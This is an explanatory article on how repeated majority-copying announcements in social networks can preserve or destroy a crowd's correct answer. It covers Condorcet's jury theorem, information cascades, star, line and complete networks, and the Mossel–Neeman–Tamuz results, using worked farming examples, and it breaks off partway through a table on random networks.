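# When Repeated Announcements in a Social Network Lead to a Correct Majority

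## What is the model, and why might a crowd find the truth?

Economists, mathematicians and computer scientists who study social learning, or how people form beliefs by listening to one another, often use the same simple model. A group of people faces a yes-or-no question that has a right answer. Each person first forms an opinion alone and is slightly more likely to be right than wrong. People then repeatedly state their opinions, hear those of the people around them, and revise their own, until nobody has a reason to change. In some social networks everyone ends up right, but in others the whole group can settle on the wrong answer even though most people had privately reached the right one.

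*Reaching Consensus via non-Bayesian Asynchronous Learning in Social Networks* (Feldman, Immorlica and colleagues, 2014) begins with an example from American farming. During a severe drought in the 1930s, farmers in the corn belt had to decide whether to plant hybrid corn, which yielded 15 to 20% more than the older open-pollinated varieties. Interviews suggest that the farmers relied mainly on their own trials and their friends' opinions. By the early 1940s, hybrids dominated the region.

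A trial on a corner of one field is weak evidence, since soil, pests or a dry month can make the worse seed look better. Suppose, for illustration, that a trial points a farmer to the right answer 55 times in 100. Researchers write this chance as 1/2 + δ, where δ, the accuracy advantage, is how much a person's own opinion beats a coin flip. Here δ is 0.05. A farmer's private signal is the conclusion they draw from the trial before hearing anyone else, and it never changes.

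### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose the farmers never discuss corn, and one day they vote on it. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that if voters judge independently, and each is right with the same probability above 1/2, then the probability that the majority is right rises with the number of voters and approaches 1 as the group grows. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) adds the remaining conditions that there are exactly two alternatives, one of them is correct, each is equally likely beforehand to be the correct one, and a simple majority decides. If each voter is instead right less than half the time, the probability that the majority is right falls towards zero as the group grows.

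For an odd number n of voters, the probability of a correct result is

$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\left(\tfrac12+\delta\right)^k\left(\tfrac12-\delta\right)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the chance that exactly k voters are right, and the sum runs over every k large enough to make a majority. With δ = 0.05, a single farmer is right 55% of the time. The majority is right 57.5% of the time among three farmers, 84.4% among 101, and 99.9% among 1,001.

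Adding two voters to an odd-numbered group can change the result only if the group had split by a single vote. If the right answer was one vote behind, both newcomers must be right to put it ahead. If it was one vote ahead, both must be wrong to put it behind. The first change is more likely than the second by a ratio of 1/2 + δ to 1/2 − δ, which is 11 to 9 for the farmers, so each added pair makes a correct majority slightly more likely.

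The majority is wrong only when bad luck outweighs the crowd's expected lead. Among 101 farmers, one expects between 55 and 56 right answers, a lead of about five over half. The typical random variation (the standard deviation) is also about five, so the majority is wrong when the number of right answers falls a little more than one standard deviation below the expected number, which happens roughly one time in six. Among 1,001 farmers, the expected lead is 50 and the standard deviation only about 16. The lead grows in proportion to the number of voters, while the standard deviation grows only with its square root.

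This also means that a crowd with half the accuracy advantage must be about four times as large to do equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems* gives the group sizes at which the majority first becomes more than 80% reliable.

| Accuracy advantage δ | Chance that one person is right | Smallest odd group that is right more than 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
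| 0.1 | 60% | 17 |
| 0.05 | 55% | 71 |
| 0.01 | 51% | 1,771 |
| 0.005 | 50.5% | 7,083 |

So a crowd's majority can be reliable even if each person is barely more accurate than a coin flip, as long as the crowd has several thousand people and their errors are unrelated.

### Why independence carries the result

That last condition matters most, because errors cancel only when people make different ones. Suppose the 1,001 farmers belong to 91 clubs of 11, and the members of each club always vote alike. Each farmer is still right 55% of the time, but the ballot now contains only 91 separate judgements, so the majority is right about 83% of the time instead of 99.9%. If all 1,001 vote alike, the majority is right only 55% of the time, and adding more people who vote the same way doesn't help.

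A secret ballot does not guarantee independent votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns against confusing two kinds of independence. Voters who never influence one another may still go wrong together because the same misleading witness or bad weather has affected them all. The entry therefore treats Condorcet's second conclusion, that a huge crowd is practically infallible, as untenable for real electorates, since a crowd cannot do better than the evidence its members share. This is a serious objection, which Feldman and colleagues avoid by assuming that private signals are independent once the right answer is fixed, as if every farmer had different soil and different weather. This assumption favors the crowd, but it is useful because if a large population still goes wrong, the cause is almost entirely what happened after the signals arrived.

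People had talked to each other. If the second of three farmers asks the first for an opinion and repeats it at the vote, those two always agree and together outvote the third. The majority is then right exactly as often as the first farmer is, 55% of the time, instead of 57.5% without the conversation. The second farmer's own trial no longer affects the result. An opinion leader can also reduce the crowd's accuracy, and Grofman and colleagues report a case in which each voter follows a single leader one time in five, which cancels the crowd's whole gain.

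Talk can also help. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, good deliberation lets people share their sources, so that each judges from more evidence. In the model, however, people exchange only verdicts, "hybrid is better" or "hybrid is no better", with nothing to show whether a verdict rests on a trial or on hearsay. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) studies a related process with equally limited communication, in which voters who have no reliable information of their own adopt or oppose the views of people they meet, including a few leaders who never change their minds. When the typical voter ends up more accurate than a coin flip, the majority is still more likely to be right than one voter picked at random. But the majority can be less accurate than if the voters had listened only to the leaders and never to one another.

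### Networks, announcements and timing

In this literature, a network is a set of people and the ties between them. Two people who share a tie are neighbours, however far apart they live, and each hears what the other states. A person's degree is the number of neighbours they have. Most farmers might have a degree of five or ten, while the man who runs the grain elevator and talks to everyone would be a hub.

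An announcement is the opinion a person is currently stating in public, which may differ from the private signal. A farmer whose trial of hybrid corn went badly may still tell people it is better because most of the farmer's friends say so, and may return to the first view if the friends change theirs. The standard rule for revising is majority dynamics: people announce whatever most of their neighbours are announcing, and fall back on the private signal in a tie. This rule is naive because two friends who agree may both be repeating a third. In *Asynchronous Majority Dynamics in Preferential Attachment Trees*, Bahrani, Immorlica and colleagues (2019) argue that it is closer to how voters behave than perfect reasoning, which they think suits financial traders better. This is a claim about people that could be tested. Their example is a citizen who wants to know which candidate's policies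 will bring more jobs, starts from her own employment history, and then hears from her friends.

The timing of announcements matters as much as the rule. Under simultaneous updating, everyone announces at once, in rounds. Nobody has heard anything before the first round, so everyone announces their private signal, as in Condorcet's vote taken aloud. Under one-at-a-time updating, nobody has announced at the start, and at each step a randomly chosen person announces or revises. Some people speak several times before others have spoken once. People who speak late have usually heard others first, so they may never reveal their private signals. Feldman and colleagues consider this the natural model wherever nobody coordinates the conversation, as in most gossip.

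Whether farmers update simultaneously or one at a time can determine whether they reach the right answer. If every farmer hears every other, a large population that updates simultaneously almost surely has the right answer by the second round. With one-at-a-time updating, the population is no more reliable than its first speaker, because of a run of copying known as a cascade.

### Two ways of ending up right

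The process stabilises when nobody would change their announcement if chosen again. Feldman and colleagues proved that this always happens, in any network. The process succeeds if it ends in a correct majority, where more than half of the people announce the right answer, or a correct consensus, where everyone does. Consensus alone does not count as success, because everyone can agree on the wrong answer.

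The difference between a consensus and a correct majority is easiest to see when people stand in a line and each hears only the person on either side. Suppose two people next to each other both have wrong private signals, and both speak before either of their outer neighbours does. From then on each has at least one neighbour who agrees, so the other neighbour can at most create a tie. Each person breaks ties by their private signal, so neither ever changes their announcement. Bahrani and colleagues call such a pair a road block. With δ = 0.05, the chance that a particular pair inside the line becomes a wrong road block is 0.45 × 0.45 for the two signals, times 1/6 for the order of speaking, or about one in thirty. A line of 1,001 people should therefore contain some 34 of them, which makes a consensus virtually impossible. The majority can still be right, and Feldman and colleagues proved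 that it is for large populations standing in a ring.

The kind of success a community needs depends on how it will use the opinions. If it is going to vote, a correct majority is enough, and the stubborn pairs don't change the result. If each farmer has to plant a field, every farmer who is wrong loses part of a harvest, so the community needs a correct consensus.

### Kinds of network

The theorems often describe networks as sparse or as expanders. In a sparse network, people have few neighbours compared with the size of the population. Feldman and colleagues list four exact definitions. The strictest requires everyone to have the same small number of neighbours, while the loosest requires only that the average be small. The loosest therefore allows a tight group in which everybody hears everybody, and such a group can cause problems. An expander is a network with no bottleneck, in which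 every sizeable group has many ties to the rest, so two villages joined by a single friendship are not an expander.

In a random network, each pair of people is connected with the same probability p, independently of every other pair. Among 10,001 people, each person has ten neighbours on average when p is 0.001, and 5,000 when p is 0.5. Mohan and Prałat (2023), in *Asynchronous Majority Dynamics on Binomial Random Graphs*, call these networks sparse when the average number of neighbours, as a share of the population, shrinks toward zero as the population grows.

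Most results hold "with high probability", meaning with a probability that approaches 1 as the network grows. How large the network must be for that probability to be close to 1 varies a good deal from one theorem to the next, and the results may be of little use for a village of fifty people.

### What talking can do to the answer

Mohan and Prałat imagine a planner who can see everyone's private signals before anyone makes an announcement. In a large population, this planner would almost certainly find the truth by counting the signals. But real people see only what their neighbours announce.

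Mossel, Neeman and Tamuz (2012), in *Majority Dynamics and Aggregation of Information in Social Networks*, study how the timing of an election affects its result. If the vote comes before any discussion, a large population is almost certain to choose correctly. If it comes after many rounds of simultaneous updating, the result depends on the network, and they constructed networks in which the wrong answer keeps a fixed chance of winning no matter how many people there are. Tamuz and Tessler (2013), in *Majority Dynamics and the Retention of Information*, consider a weaker requirement than a correct vote, which is that someone who saw only the opinions left after many rounds could still work out the truth by some method. This is not possible in general, but it is possible for a large family of networks in which no degree exceeds a fixed limit.

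Feldman and colleagues distinguish suppression of information, in which people copy others before revealing their own private signals, from loss of information, in which people reveal their signals but copying then overwrites them. Both can occur when people update one at a time, and the remedies conflict. Having few ties keeps the early announcements independent of one another, while good connections spread the majority's view to everyone.

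They suggest that the corn farmers got it right and investors in the American housing market of the 2000s did not because farmers mostly talked to the people near them, while investors could watch nearly everyone. This explanation is thin as history, since farmers also saw a harvest every year, which is much better evidence than a rising house price. But the comparison does make the problem clear. With 1,001 farmers, the trial plots contain the right answer 99.9% of the time before any of the farmers talk to each other. The question is when talking preserves and spreads that answer, and when it destroys it.

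## What happens, step by step, when each person copies the majority of their neighbours?

Feldman and colleagues define one-at-a-time updating exactly. At each step the random draw gives all n people in the network the same chance of speaking. Let R be the number of the speaker's neighbours who are currently announcing the right answer, and W the number currently announcing the wrong one. The person then announces

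$$\begin{cases}\text{the right answer} & \text{if } R>W\\ \text{the wrong answer} & \text{if } R<W\\ \text{their private signal} & \text{if } R=W\end{cases}$$

A person can follow this rule without knowing which answer is right, because it only compares how many neighbours have announced each answer. Neighbours who haven't spoken aren't counted, so a person whose neighbours are all silent has a 0 to 0 tie and announces their private signal. A person's own previous announcement isn't counted either.

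Each person uses their private signal only when their neighbours' announcements are evenly split, and a lead of one neighbour overrides it. A farmer who has spent a season on a trial will therefore ignore its result if only one friend has spoken and that friend disagrees. This is a strong assumption, and Mohan and Prałat expect that people in laboratory experiments would keep their own signal when the lead is that small.

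Other models handle even splits differently. The survey *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) describes one in which people facing an even split keep their current opinion, and another in which they flip a coin. In both, everyone holds a public opinion from the start, so there is no silent phase and no private signal to return to.

### Six farmers

Suppose hybrid corn really is better, and six farmers are linked as follows: Ada–Ben, Ben–Cora, Ben–Dan, Cora–Dan, Dan–Ella and Ella–Finn. Ben, Cora, Dan and Finn got the right answer from their trials, and Ada and Ella got the wrong one. Here is one possible run.

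| Step | Speaker | Private signal | What the neighbours are announcing | Announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada | wrong | nothing yet | wrong |
| 2 | Ben | right | Ada wrong | wrong |
| 3 | Finn | right | nothing yet | right |
| 4 | Ella | wrong | Finn right | right |
| 5 | Dan | right | Ben wrong, Ella right | right |
| 6 | Cora | right | Ben wrong, Dan right | right |
| 7 | Ben | right | Ada wrong, Cora right, Dan right | right |
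| 8 | Ada | wrong | Ben right | right |

After step 8 everyone announces the right answer, and nobody would change if chosen again. Ben dropped a correct signal at step 2 because Ada was the only neighbour he could hear, and he returned to it at step 7, when Cora and Dan outvoted her. Copying also helped Ella, who gave up a wrong signal at step 4.

Dan's turn at step 5 decided the outcome. He had heard one neighbour announce each answer, so he went by his own trial, which left Cora's neighbours evenly split too. If Dan had spoken before Ella, he would have heard only Ben's wrong answer and repeated it.

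Now suppose that the same six people, with the same signals, speak in alphabetical order instead. Ada announces the wrong answer and Ben copies her. Cora hears only Ben and copies him. Dan hears Ben and Cora and copies them, Ella copies Dan, and Finn copies Ella. All six announce the wrong answer, although four had privately reached the right one, and no later draw can change their announcements.

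### Why the process always stops

Ben changed his mind once, and in a larger network people may do so many times. Feldman and colleagues prove that the changes must run out by keeping a score that starts at a known value, never goes below zero, and falls with every change. The score has two parts:

- one point for each person whose announcement differs from their private signal, or who hasn't announced yet;
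- two points for each link whose two ends disagree, or on which at least one end hasn't announced yet.

With n people and m links, the score starts at n + 2m. A change is either a first announcement or a switch from one answer to the other, and there are four cases to check.

If a person speaks for the first time and no neighbour has spoken, they state their signal. This removes their own point and leaves the links unchanged, so the score falls by 1.

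If a person speaks for the first time after some neighbours have spoken, the announcement matches that of at least one of those neighbours. The link to that neighbour loses its two points, no other link gains any, and the person's own point either stays or disappears, so the score falls by at least 2.

When an even split makes a person switch, they go from contradicting their signal to matching it. The number of disagreeing links stays the same, because half of their announcing neighbours disagreed with them before and the other half disagree now. The score therefore falls by 1.

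When a person switches to follow a majority of their neighbours, more of their links change from disagreement to agreement than the reverse. Each disagreeing link counts two points, so this lowers the score by at least two. The person may now contradict their own signal, which adds one point, but the score still falls by at least one. If a disagreeing link counted only one point, the two changes could cancel.

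The score is a whole number, so there can be at most n + 2m changes, including first announcements. For the six farmers, that is 6 + 12 = 18. In the run shown in the table, the score went 18, 17, 15, 14, 12, 9, 6, 3, 2, and the process stopped after eight changes. The remaining two points come from Ada and Ella, whose final announcements contradicted their own signals.

The proof depends on how people handle even splits. If they broke ties by flipping a coin, the process might never stop. For example, a person could have just two friends, one in each of two trios of mutual friends, with the trios unanimous for opposite answers. Every member of a trio has two friends who agree with them, so the trios never change their answers, and the person between them flips a coin at every turn forever.

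The proof also doesn't use δ or depend on which signals are right, so it shows that the process ends but not that it ends with a correct majority.

When everyone updates at the same time, the process does not always stop. Tamuz and Tessler cite a classical result that in any finite network, each person either settles on one answer or ends up switching between the two every round. Their own proof follows an approach from Goles and Olivos and uses a similar score, which compares what people say in one round with what their neighbours said in the round before. The score stops falling once everyone repeats what they said two rounds earlier.

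In the first round, each of the six farmers states their own signal. In the second round, everyone is right except Finn, who copies Ella's wrong first announcement just as Ella switches to the right answer. From then on, Ella and Finn take turns being wrong while the other four stay right.

### How long it takes

Until the process settles, at least one person would change if chosen, so each step produces a change with probability at least 1/n. The average wait for the next change is therefore at most n steps. There are at most n + 2m changes, so the expected total is at most n² + 2nm steps. For 1,001 farmers with ten neighbours each, the bound is about 11 million steps, or 11,000 turns per farmer. Later papers give the bound as a multiple of n², which is only correct when the number of links is roughly proportional to the number of people.

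The estimate is far too pessimistic for most networks. Bahrani and colleagues found a better one that depends on the diameter D, the number of links between the two people who are furthest apart. With high probability, the last change comes within

$$8\,n\cdot\max\{2\ln n,\; D+1\}$$

steps. They show that every change of mind goes back to somebody's first announcement, which has passed from neighbour to neighbour until it reached the person who changed. Each link on the way costs a wait of about n steps, until the draw picks the next person. Once every first announcement has had time to reach everyone, no changes are left.

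If 1,001 farmers are never more than six links apart, the formula gives about 111,000 steps, a hundredth of the earlier figure. The bound can't be improved much in such a network, because the process can't settle until everyone has spoken at least once, and random draws take about 7,500 steps on average to reach all 1,001 people. On a long line, the diameter is nearly n, so the older bound is better.

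Bahrani and colleagues give a proof only for trees, which are networks without loops, so a single route joins any two people. They say in a footnote that the result holds for every network, and Mohan and Prałat state it in that general form. In a network with loops, an announcement can arrive by a route much longer than the diameter, so the general result is less certain than the one for trees.

### Everyone hears everyone

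In a complete network, everyone is a neighbour of everyone else. The first speaker has heard no one, so they announce their private signal. The second speaker copies that opinion, the third copies the first two, and so on. If the first speaker's turn comes round again, everyone else who has spoken agrees with them. The whole population therefore ends up repeating one person's signal, which is correct with probability 1/2 + δ. With δ = 0.1, there is a 40% chance that everyone is wrong, regardless of the population's size.

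In a complete network of 1,001 people who all update at once, each person in the second round follows the majority of the other 1,000 signals, or their own signal if the others split evenly. This always matches the majority of all 1,001 signals, so everyone is right whenever most of the signals were right. With δ = 0.1, the chance of a mistake is less than one in a billion.

Mohan and Prałat prove that dense random networks can also reach a wrong consensus when people update one at a time, with a probability that doesn't tend to zero as the network grows.

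### Where the idea of a cascade comes from

Economists described this kind of failure two decades before Feldman and colleagues, in people who reason perfectly. Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992) gives the example of 100 people choosing one after another between two restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows beforehand that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private signal, and all the signals are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of them favour B, but the one person whose signal favours A chooses first.

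The first person goes to A. The second infers that the first had a signal for A, which cancels their own signal for B. That leaves only the 51% prior probability that A is better, so they go to A as well. The second person would have gone to A whatever their own signal was, so the third learns nothing from that choice and is in the same position as the second. All 100 people eat at A, though their combined information makes it practically certain that B is better.

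If the second person had followed their own signal, the third would have gone to B, and so would everyone after. Banerjee calls this harm to others the herd externality. The second person made the best choice available to them, but that choice hid their signal from the 98 people after them. Banerjee points out that people who didn't yet know their place in the queue might all agree to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice.

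This remedy would also work for people who copy the majority. Suppose that in the complete network of 1,001 people with δ = 0.1, the first 101 speakers announced their own signals without listening to anyone else. Everyone would then adopt the majority view of those 101, and the chance of a wrong consensus would drop from 40% to about 2%.

The word "cascade" comes from Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. In their main example, people decide in turn whether to adopt or reject something, and each sees all earlier decisions but not the signals behind them. The first person follows their own signal. The second person makes the same choice if their signal agrees with it, and otherwise tosses a coin because the evidence is balanced.

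Suppose the first two people both adopt. The third person knows that the first had a favourable signal and that the second probably did too. Together these outweigh one unfavourable signal, so the third adopts whatever their own signal is. Later people therefore learn nothing about the third person's signal from that decision. The fourth person reasons in the same way and also adopts, and so does everyone after them. If the first two disagree, their decisions cancel out and the third person decides as if they were first.

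Even when signals are barely better than coin flips, the chance that no cascade has begun after ten people is below 0.1%. With signals that are right with probability 1/2 + δ, their formula for the chance that the cascade is a correct one simplifies to

$$\frac12+\frac{\delta}{\tfrac34+\delta^2}$$

For δ = 0.1 this is 63%, compared with 60% for people who copy the majority in a complete network. Perfect reasoning adds only three percentage points because reasoners also stop revealing their signals almost at once. They start copying when one side leads by two, instead of by one as majority copiers do.

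The two kinds of cascade differ in how easily they break. Careful reasoners know that a thousand identical decisions may rest on only two signals, so a small amount of new public evidence can reverse their cascade. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch use this to explain why fads end suddenly. People who copy the majority count each announcement as a separate vote, so once a few of them have agreed, a single person who keeps announcing the opposite would change nobody's mind.

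Banerjee's term "herd" and the term "cascade" mean nearly the same thing in the original papers. A later survey, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), defines a herd as everyone acting alike from some point on, and a cascade as people acting regardless of their own signals. If people could see each other's signals as well as their decisions, they would eventually herd on the right choice. The survey's real examples of copying include transplant patients who turn down good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had refused them.

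### One centre and a thousand leaves

A star has one person at the centre who is linked to everyone else, while the others, called leaves, are linked only to the centre. Although the centre has so much influence, the star is more reliable than the complete network. It does very well when people update one at a time, because the centre usually hears from many leaves before speaking.

Feldman and colleagues prove that everyone in a star network settles on whatever the centre says first. If the centre first announces the right answer, at least half of the leaves that have spoken are already announcing it. From then on, every leaf copies the centre when its turn comes, so the leaves' support for that answer can only grow and the centre never has a reason to change. The same argument applies if the centre starts with the wrong answer.

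The outcome therefore depends on how many leaves speak before the centre does. With 1,000 leaves, the centre is equally likely to be first, last or anywhere in between, so the number of leaves it hears is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1,000. Those leaves have had nobody to listen to, so each has stated a private signal, and the signals are independent. Write e(k) for the chance that the centre's first announcement is wrong after hearing k leaves. The chance that the whole star ends up wrong is the average of these:

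$$\frac{1}{1001}\sum_{k=0}^{1000} e(k)$$

With δ = 0.1, the centre is wrong 40% of the time if it has heard nobody, about 25% of the time after hearing ten leaves, and about 2% of the time after hearing 100. These probabilities shrink so fast that their sum over all 1,001 possible places for the centre in the speaking order is about 12. The chance of a wrong consensus is their average, 12/1,001 or about 1.2%, compared with 40% on the complete network.

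For a large star with L leaves, the sum works out to

$$\Pr(\text{wrong consensus})\approx\frac{1-4\delta^2}{8\delta^2\,(L+1)}$$

The error is inversely proportional to the number of leaves, and halving the accuracy advantage roughly quadruples it. With δ = 0.05 and 1,000 leaves, the error is about 4.9%, compared with about 0.1% for a secret ballot, because there is always some chance that the centre speaks too early. Feldman and colleagues' proof uses a cruder estimate, which shows that the error approaches zero as the star grows but guarantees only that it is below 35% for 1,000 leaves and δ = 0.1.

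When everyone on the star updates simultaneously, each person states their own signal in the first round. In the second round the centre adopts the majority view of the leaves, which is almost certainly right, but all the leaves adopt the centre's original signal, which is wrong 40% of the time. If that signal was wrong, the centre and the leaves keep swapping answers forever, and all 1,000 leaves are wrong in every other round. So neither way of timing announcements is better for every network, since the complete network does well if everyone speaks at once and the star does well if the centre is likely to speak late.

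### People in a line

When two neighbours on a line lock in a signal they share, they form a road block, whose answer can be right or wrong. With 1,001 people and δ = 0.1, there are on average about 60 road blocks with the right answer and 27 with the wrong one. No opinion can cross a road block, so the line breaks into short stretches that settle separately.

Within a stretch, a wrong answer can spread a long way and still disappear. Suppose one person with a wrong signal speaks first, and the next four people, who all have right signals, copy it one after another. The sixth person then announces the right answer. When the fifth person's turn comes again, their two neighbours disagree, so they fall back on their own signal and switch to the right answer. The fourth person now has an even split and switches too, followed by the third and then the second.

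This recovery is possible because each person has only two neighbours, so one dissenting neighbour creates a tie and the person goes back to their private signal. On a complete network of 1,001 people, a tie would take 500 dissenting neighbours. Recovery also depends on the tie rule. If people kept their current opinion in a tie, as in one of the models in *Opinion Dynamics*, the fifth person would hear one correct and one wrong neighbour and stay wrong.

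The unwinding stops at any two neighbours who both have wrong signals and are both announcing them. These pairs can also trap other people, since someone with a right signal who stands between two such pairs hears the wrong answer from both sides and will repeat it forever.

Simultaneous updating makes the disagreement permanent even sooner. After the first round, any two neighbours with matching signals are already a fixed pair. With δ = 0.1, both people are wrong in about 16% of neighbouring pairs, or about 160 pairs on the line.

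With either kind of timing, correct pairs outnumber wrong ones by more than two to one. The barriers that keep the truth from spreading also keep any one early speaker from misleading everybody. Bahrani and colleagues conjecture that a correct majority survives on every large tree when people update one at a time.

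## How does a small individual advantage grow from round to round?

Suppose a farmer hears from three neighbours who have each run a separate trial and are each right with probability p. The majority of the three is right when all three are right or exactly two are, which has probability

$$p^3+3p^2(1-p)=3p^2-2p^3$$

If a farmer's three neighbours have run separate trials and each is right 60% of the time, their majority is right 64.8% of the time. Now suppose that each of the three had instead copied the majority of three neighbours of their own, and that all nine of those people had run separate trials and were each right 60% of the time. Each of the three is then right 64.8% of the time, and their majority is right 71.6% of the time.

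One layer of listening turns an accuracy advantage of δ into 3δ/2 − 2δ³. A small advantage therefore grows by about half with each layer, and the growth slows only as people approach certainty. Farmers who started at 60% accuracy would reach 99.8% after six layers.

Those six layers combine the results of 3⁶ = 729 separate trials. If the farmer could count all 729 directly, the majority would be wrong less than once in ten million times, compared with about once in 400 with the layers. Each layer loses information because people report a two-to-one vote in the same words as a unanimous one.

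The advantage grows much faster when each person hears more people at once. Suppose a farmer has 100 neighbours who each announce a private signal that is right 55% of the time. The farmer's own signal settles a 50–50 split, so the farmer in effect follows the majority of 101 signals, which is right about 84% of the time. One round of listening raises the advantage almost sevenfold, from 0.05 to 0.34.

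In a real network the layers overlap. The farmer's neighbours may know each other, and each of them has also heard the farmer, whose own trial comes back as if it were new evidence. The overlap is worst on a ring, where everyone hears only two people. Mossel and colleagues worked out exactly how accurate each person on a very large ring ends up under simultaneous updating, if people facing an even split keep their current opinion:

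$$\frac12+\frac{5\delta-4\delta^3}{3+4\delta^2}$$

People who start with a 60% chance of being correct end with a 66.3% chance. For small δ, their advantage over 50% grows by two thirds in total, however long they keep talking.

### Why an announcement is never less accurate than a signal

Overlap slows the growth, but Mossel and colleagues proved that, under two conditions, it can't leave people worse off on average than if they had relied only on their own trials.

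For a fixed network and speaking order, a person's announcement at a given moment depends only on everyone's private signals. The announcement is monotone if changing someone's signal from wrong to right can never change the announcement from right to wrong. It is odd if reversing every signal reverses the announcement, so the process treats the two answers alike. By the theorem, if the signals are independent, each is right with probability 1/2 + δ, and the announcement is monotone and odd, then the announcement is right with probability at least 1/2 + δ.

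Copying the majority meets both conditions. To check the first, change one farmer's signal from wrong to right and replay the conversation in the same order. If anything changes, the first change is that this farmer announces the right answer instead of the wrong one. Anyone who later listens to this farmer hears the same people as before, with one more of them right, so the majority they hear can only move towards the right answer. The same reasoning applies to whoever listens to them, and so on. The rule meets the second condition because it compares two counts and treats both answers alike. If every signal is reversed, the counts swap, and a tie remains a tie, which the farmer's reversed signal then settles the other way.

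This works for any order of speaking, including a random one. Feldman and colleagues use it for one-at-a-time updating, where it covers everyone who has spoken so far. The theorem therefore applies to every announcement, at any time and on any network.

Both conditions, monotonicity and treating the two answers alike, are necessary. Suppose a farmer switches to hybrid corn only if all three neighbours recommend it. This rule is monotone, but it favours the old seed. If hybrid corn is better and each neighbour is independently right 60% of the time, the farmer chooses correctly only 21.6% of the time. A farmer who always contradicts one neighbour treats the two answers alike but isn't monotone, and is right 40% of the time. Mossel and colleagues point out that people who reason perfectly can also break monotonicity, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

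The proof tracks how the accuracy of the announcement, A(p), changes as the accuracy of the signals, p, rises from 1/2. At p = 1/2, any set of signals is as likely as its reverse. Since the announcement is odd, meaning that reversing every signal reverses the announcement, exactly one of the two sets leads to the right answer. So A(1/2) = 1/2.

Raising p slightly makes a few wrong signals right. This changes the announcement only if one of those signals was pivotal, meaning that changing it alone would change the announcement. Monotonicity makes every such change an improvement, so the slope of A is the expected number of pivotal signals. For the farmer with three neighbours, each neighbour's signal is pivotal when the other two disagree. At p = 1/2 this happens half the time, so the slope is 3 × 1/2 = 1.5, which matches the growth by half found above. With 101 signals, each is pivotal about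 8% of the time and the slope is about 8.

A standard result in probability, the Efron–Stein inequality, puts a lower limit on that slope:

$$A'(p)\;\ge\;\frac{A(p)\,\bigl(1-A(p)\bigr)}{p\,(1-p)}$$

Dividing both sides by A(1 − A) shows that, as p rises, the log odds that the announcement is right, log(A/(1 − A)), increase at least as fast as the log odds that a signal is right, log(p/(1 − p)). Both start from even odds, so the announcement is at least as likely to be right as a signal. Mossel and colleagues prove the same result by contradiction, considering the first point where A would drop below p.

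The two accuracies are equal only if the announcement depends on a single person's signal.

### Why the majority can still be wrong

When people on the complete network update one at a time, everyone repeats the first speaker, so every announcement is right with probability 1/2 + δ, the theorem's lower bound. With δ = 0.1 and 1,001 people, the average number of right announcements over many runs is about 601, the same as in a secret ballot. In the secret ballot, the number is nearly always within 50 of that average. On the complete network, all 1,001 announcements are right in 60% of runs and all are wrong in the other 40%. The majority is therefore wrong with probability 1/2 − δ, even though each person is as likely to be right as before anyone spoke.

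A correct majority depends on how strongly people's announcements are correlated, which the theorem doesn't address. The variance of the number of right announcements measures this. For n people, it is the sum of the covariances over all n² ordered pairs, including each person paired with themselves. The covariance is zero if two announcements are independent and is never more than 1/4. If a share s of all pairs are not independent, the variance is therefore at most sn²/4.

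By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that a quantity lands at least t away from its average is at most its variance divided by t². The average number of right announcements is at least (1/2 + δ)n, so a correct majority fails only if the number falls at least δn below average. Therefore

$$\Pr(\text{no correct majority})\;\le\;\frac{s\,n^2/4}{(\delta n)^2}=\frac{s}{4\delta^2}$$

With δ = 0.1 the limit is 25s. The table compares it with the true chance of error for three groups of 1,001 people.

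| Group | Share of pairs that are not independent | Limit from Chebyshev's inequality | True chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret ballot | 1/1,001 | 2.5% | less than one in a billion |
| 91 clubs of 11 that always vote alike | 1/91 | 27% | about 3% |
| Complete network, one at a time | 1 | none | 40% |

The inequality is crude because it allows for the worst possible distribution with a given variance. It is still useful because it reduces a question about the whole network to counting the pairs of people who could have been influenced by the same private signal.

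Under simultaneous updating, a first-round announcement depends only on the speaker's own signal, and in each later round it can depend on signals one link further away. Suppose there are a million people with ten neighbours each. In the second round, two announcements can share a source only if the speakers are at most two links apart. Nobody has more than 100 others within that distance, so s is at most about one in 10,000 and the chance of a wrong majority is at most 0.25%. In the third round, the distance is four links, which can include up to 8,200 others, and the bound rises to 21%. In the fourth round, it is six links and up to 664,300 others, and the inequality no longer guarantees anything. A correct majority may still be likely at that point, but proving it takes a different argument.

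Feldman and colleagues do the count for one-at-a-time updating by working backwards from a person's latest announcement. They find what each neighbour had last announced before it, then what the neighbours' neighbours had announced before that, and so on. Only the people they reach this way could have had signals that affected the announcement. If nobody has more than d neighbours, this group very probably has fewer than x members after n ln x/(2d) steps. In a large network, the groups for two people picked at random then almost never share a member, so the variance is small and most announcements are right.

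The guarantee improves extremely slowly as the population n grows. The bound on the chance of failure is about 1,025/(δ ln x)², where x must be smaller than ln n. With δ = 0.1, the bound drops below 100% only for populations larger than e raised to the power e³²⁰. The proof shows that failure becomes rare as n goes to infinity, but it gives no useful bound for any population that could exist.

### How fast a lead grows on a random network

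Under simultaneous updating, a large population starts with a correct majority, so the question is whether its lead grows.

Let L be the lead, the number of people announcing the right answer minus the number announcing the wrong one. In a random network, a person's d neighbours are like a random sample of the population. Among them, right announcements outnumber wrong ones by dL/n on average, while chance moves the difference by about √d in either direction. As long as the average is much smaller than the chance variation, a person hears a correct majority with probability

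$$\frac12+\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\cdot\frac{\sqrt d\,L}{n}$$

Across n people, the individual advantage adds up to a new lead of about √(2/π)·√d·L, or 0.8√d times the old lead L, where d is the number of neighbours each person has. With 100 neighbours, the lead grows about eightfold per round.

Suppose a million people have an average of 100 neighbours each, and 500,500 of them start with the right answer. The right answer leads by 1,000, about the typical gap between heads and tails in a million coin flips.

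| Round | Lead | Share announcing the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 50.05% |
| 2 | 8,000 | 50.4% |
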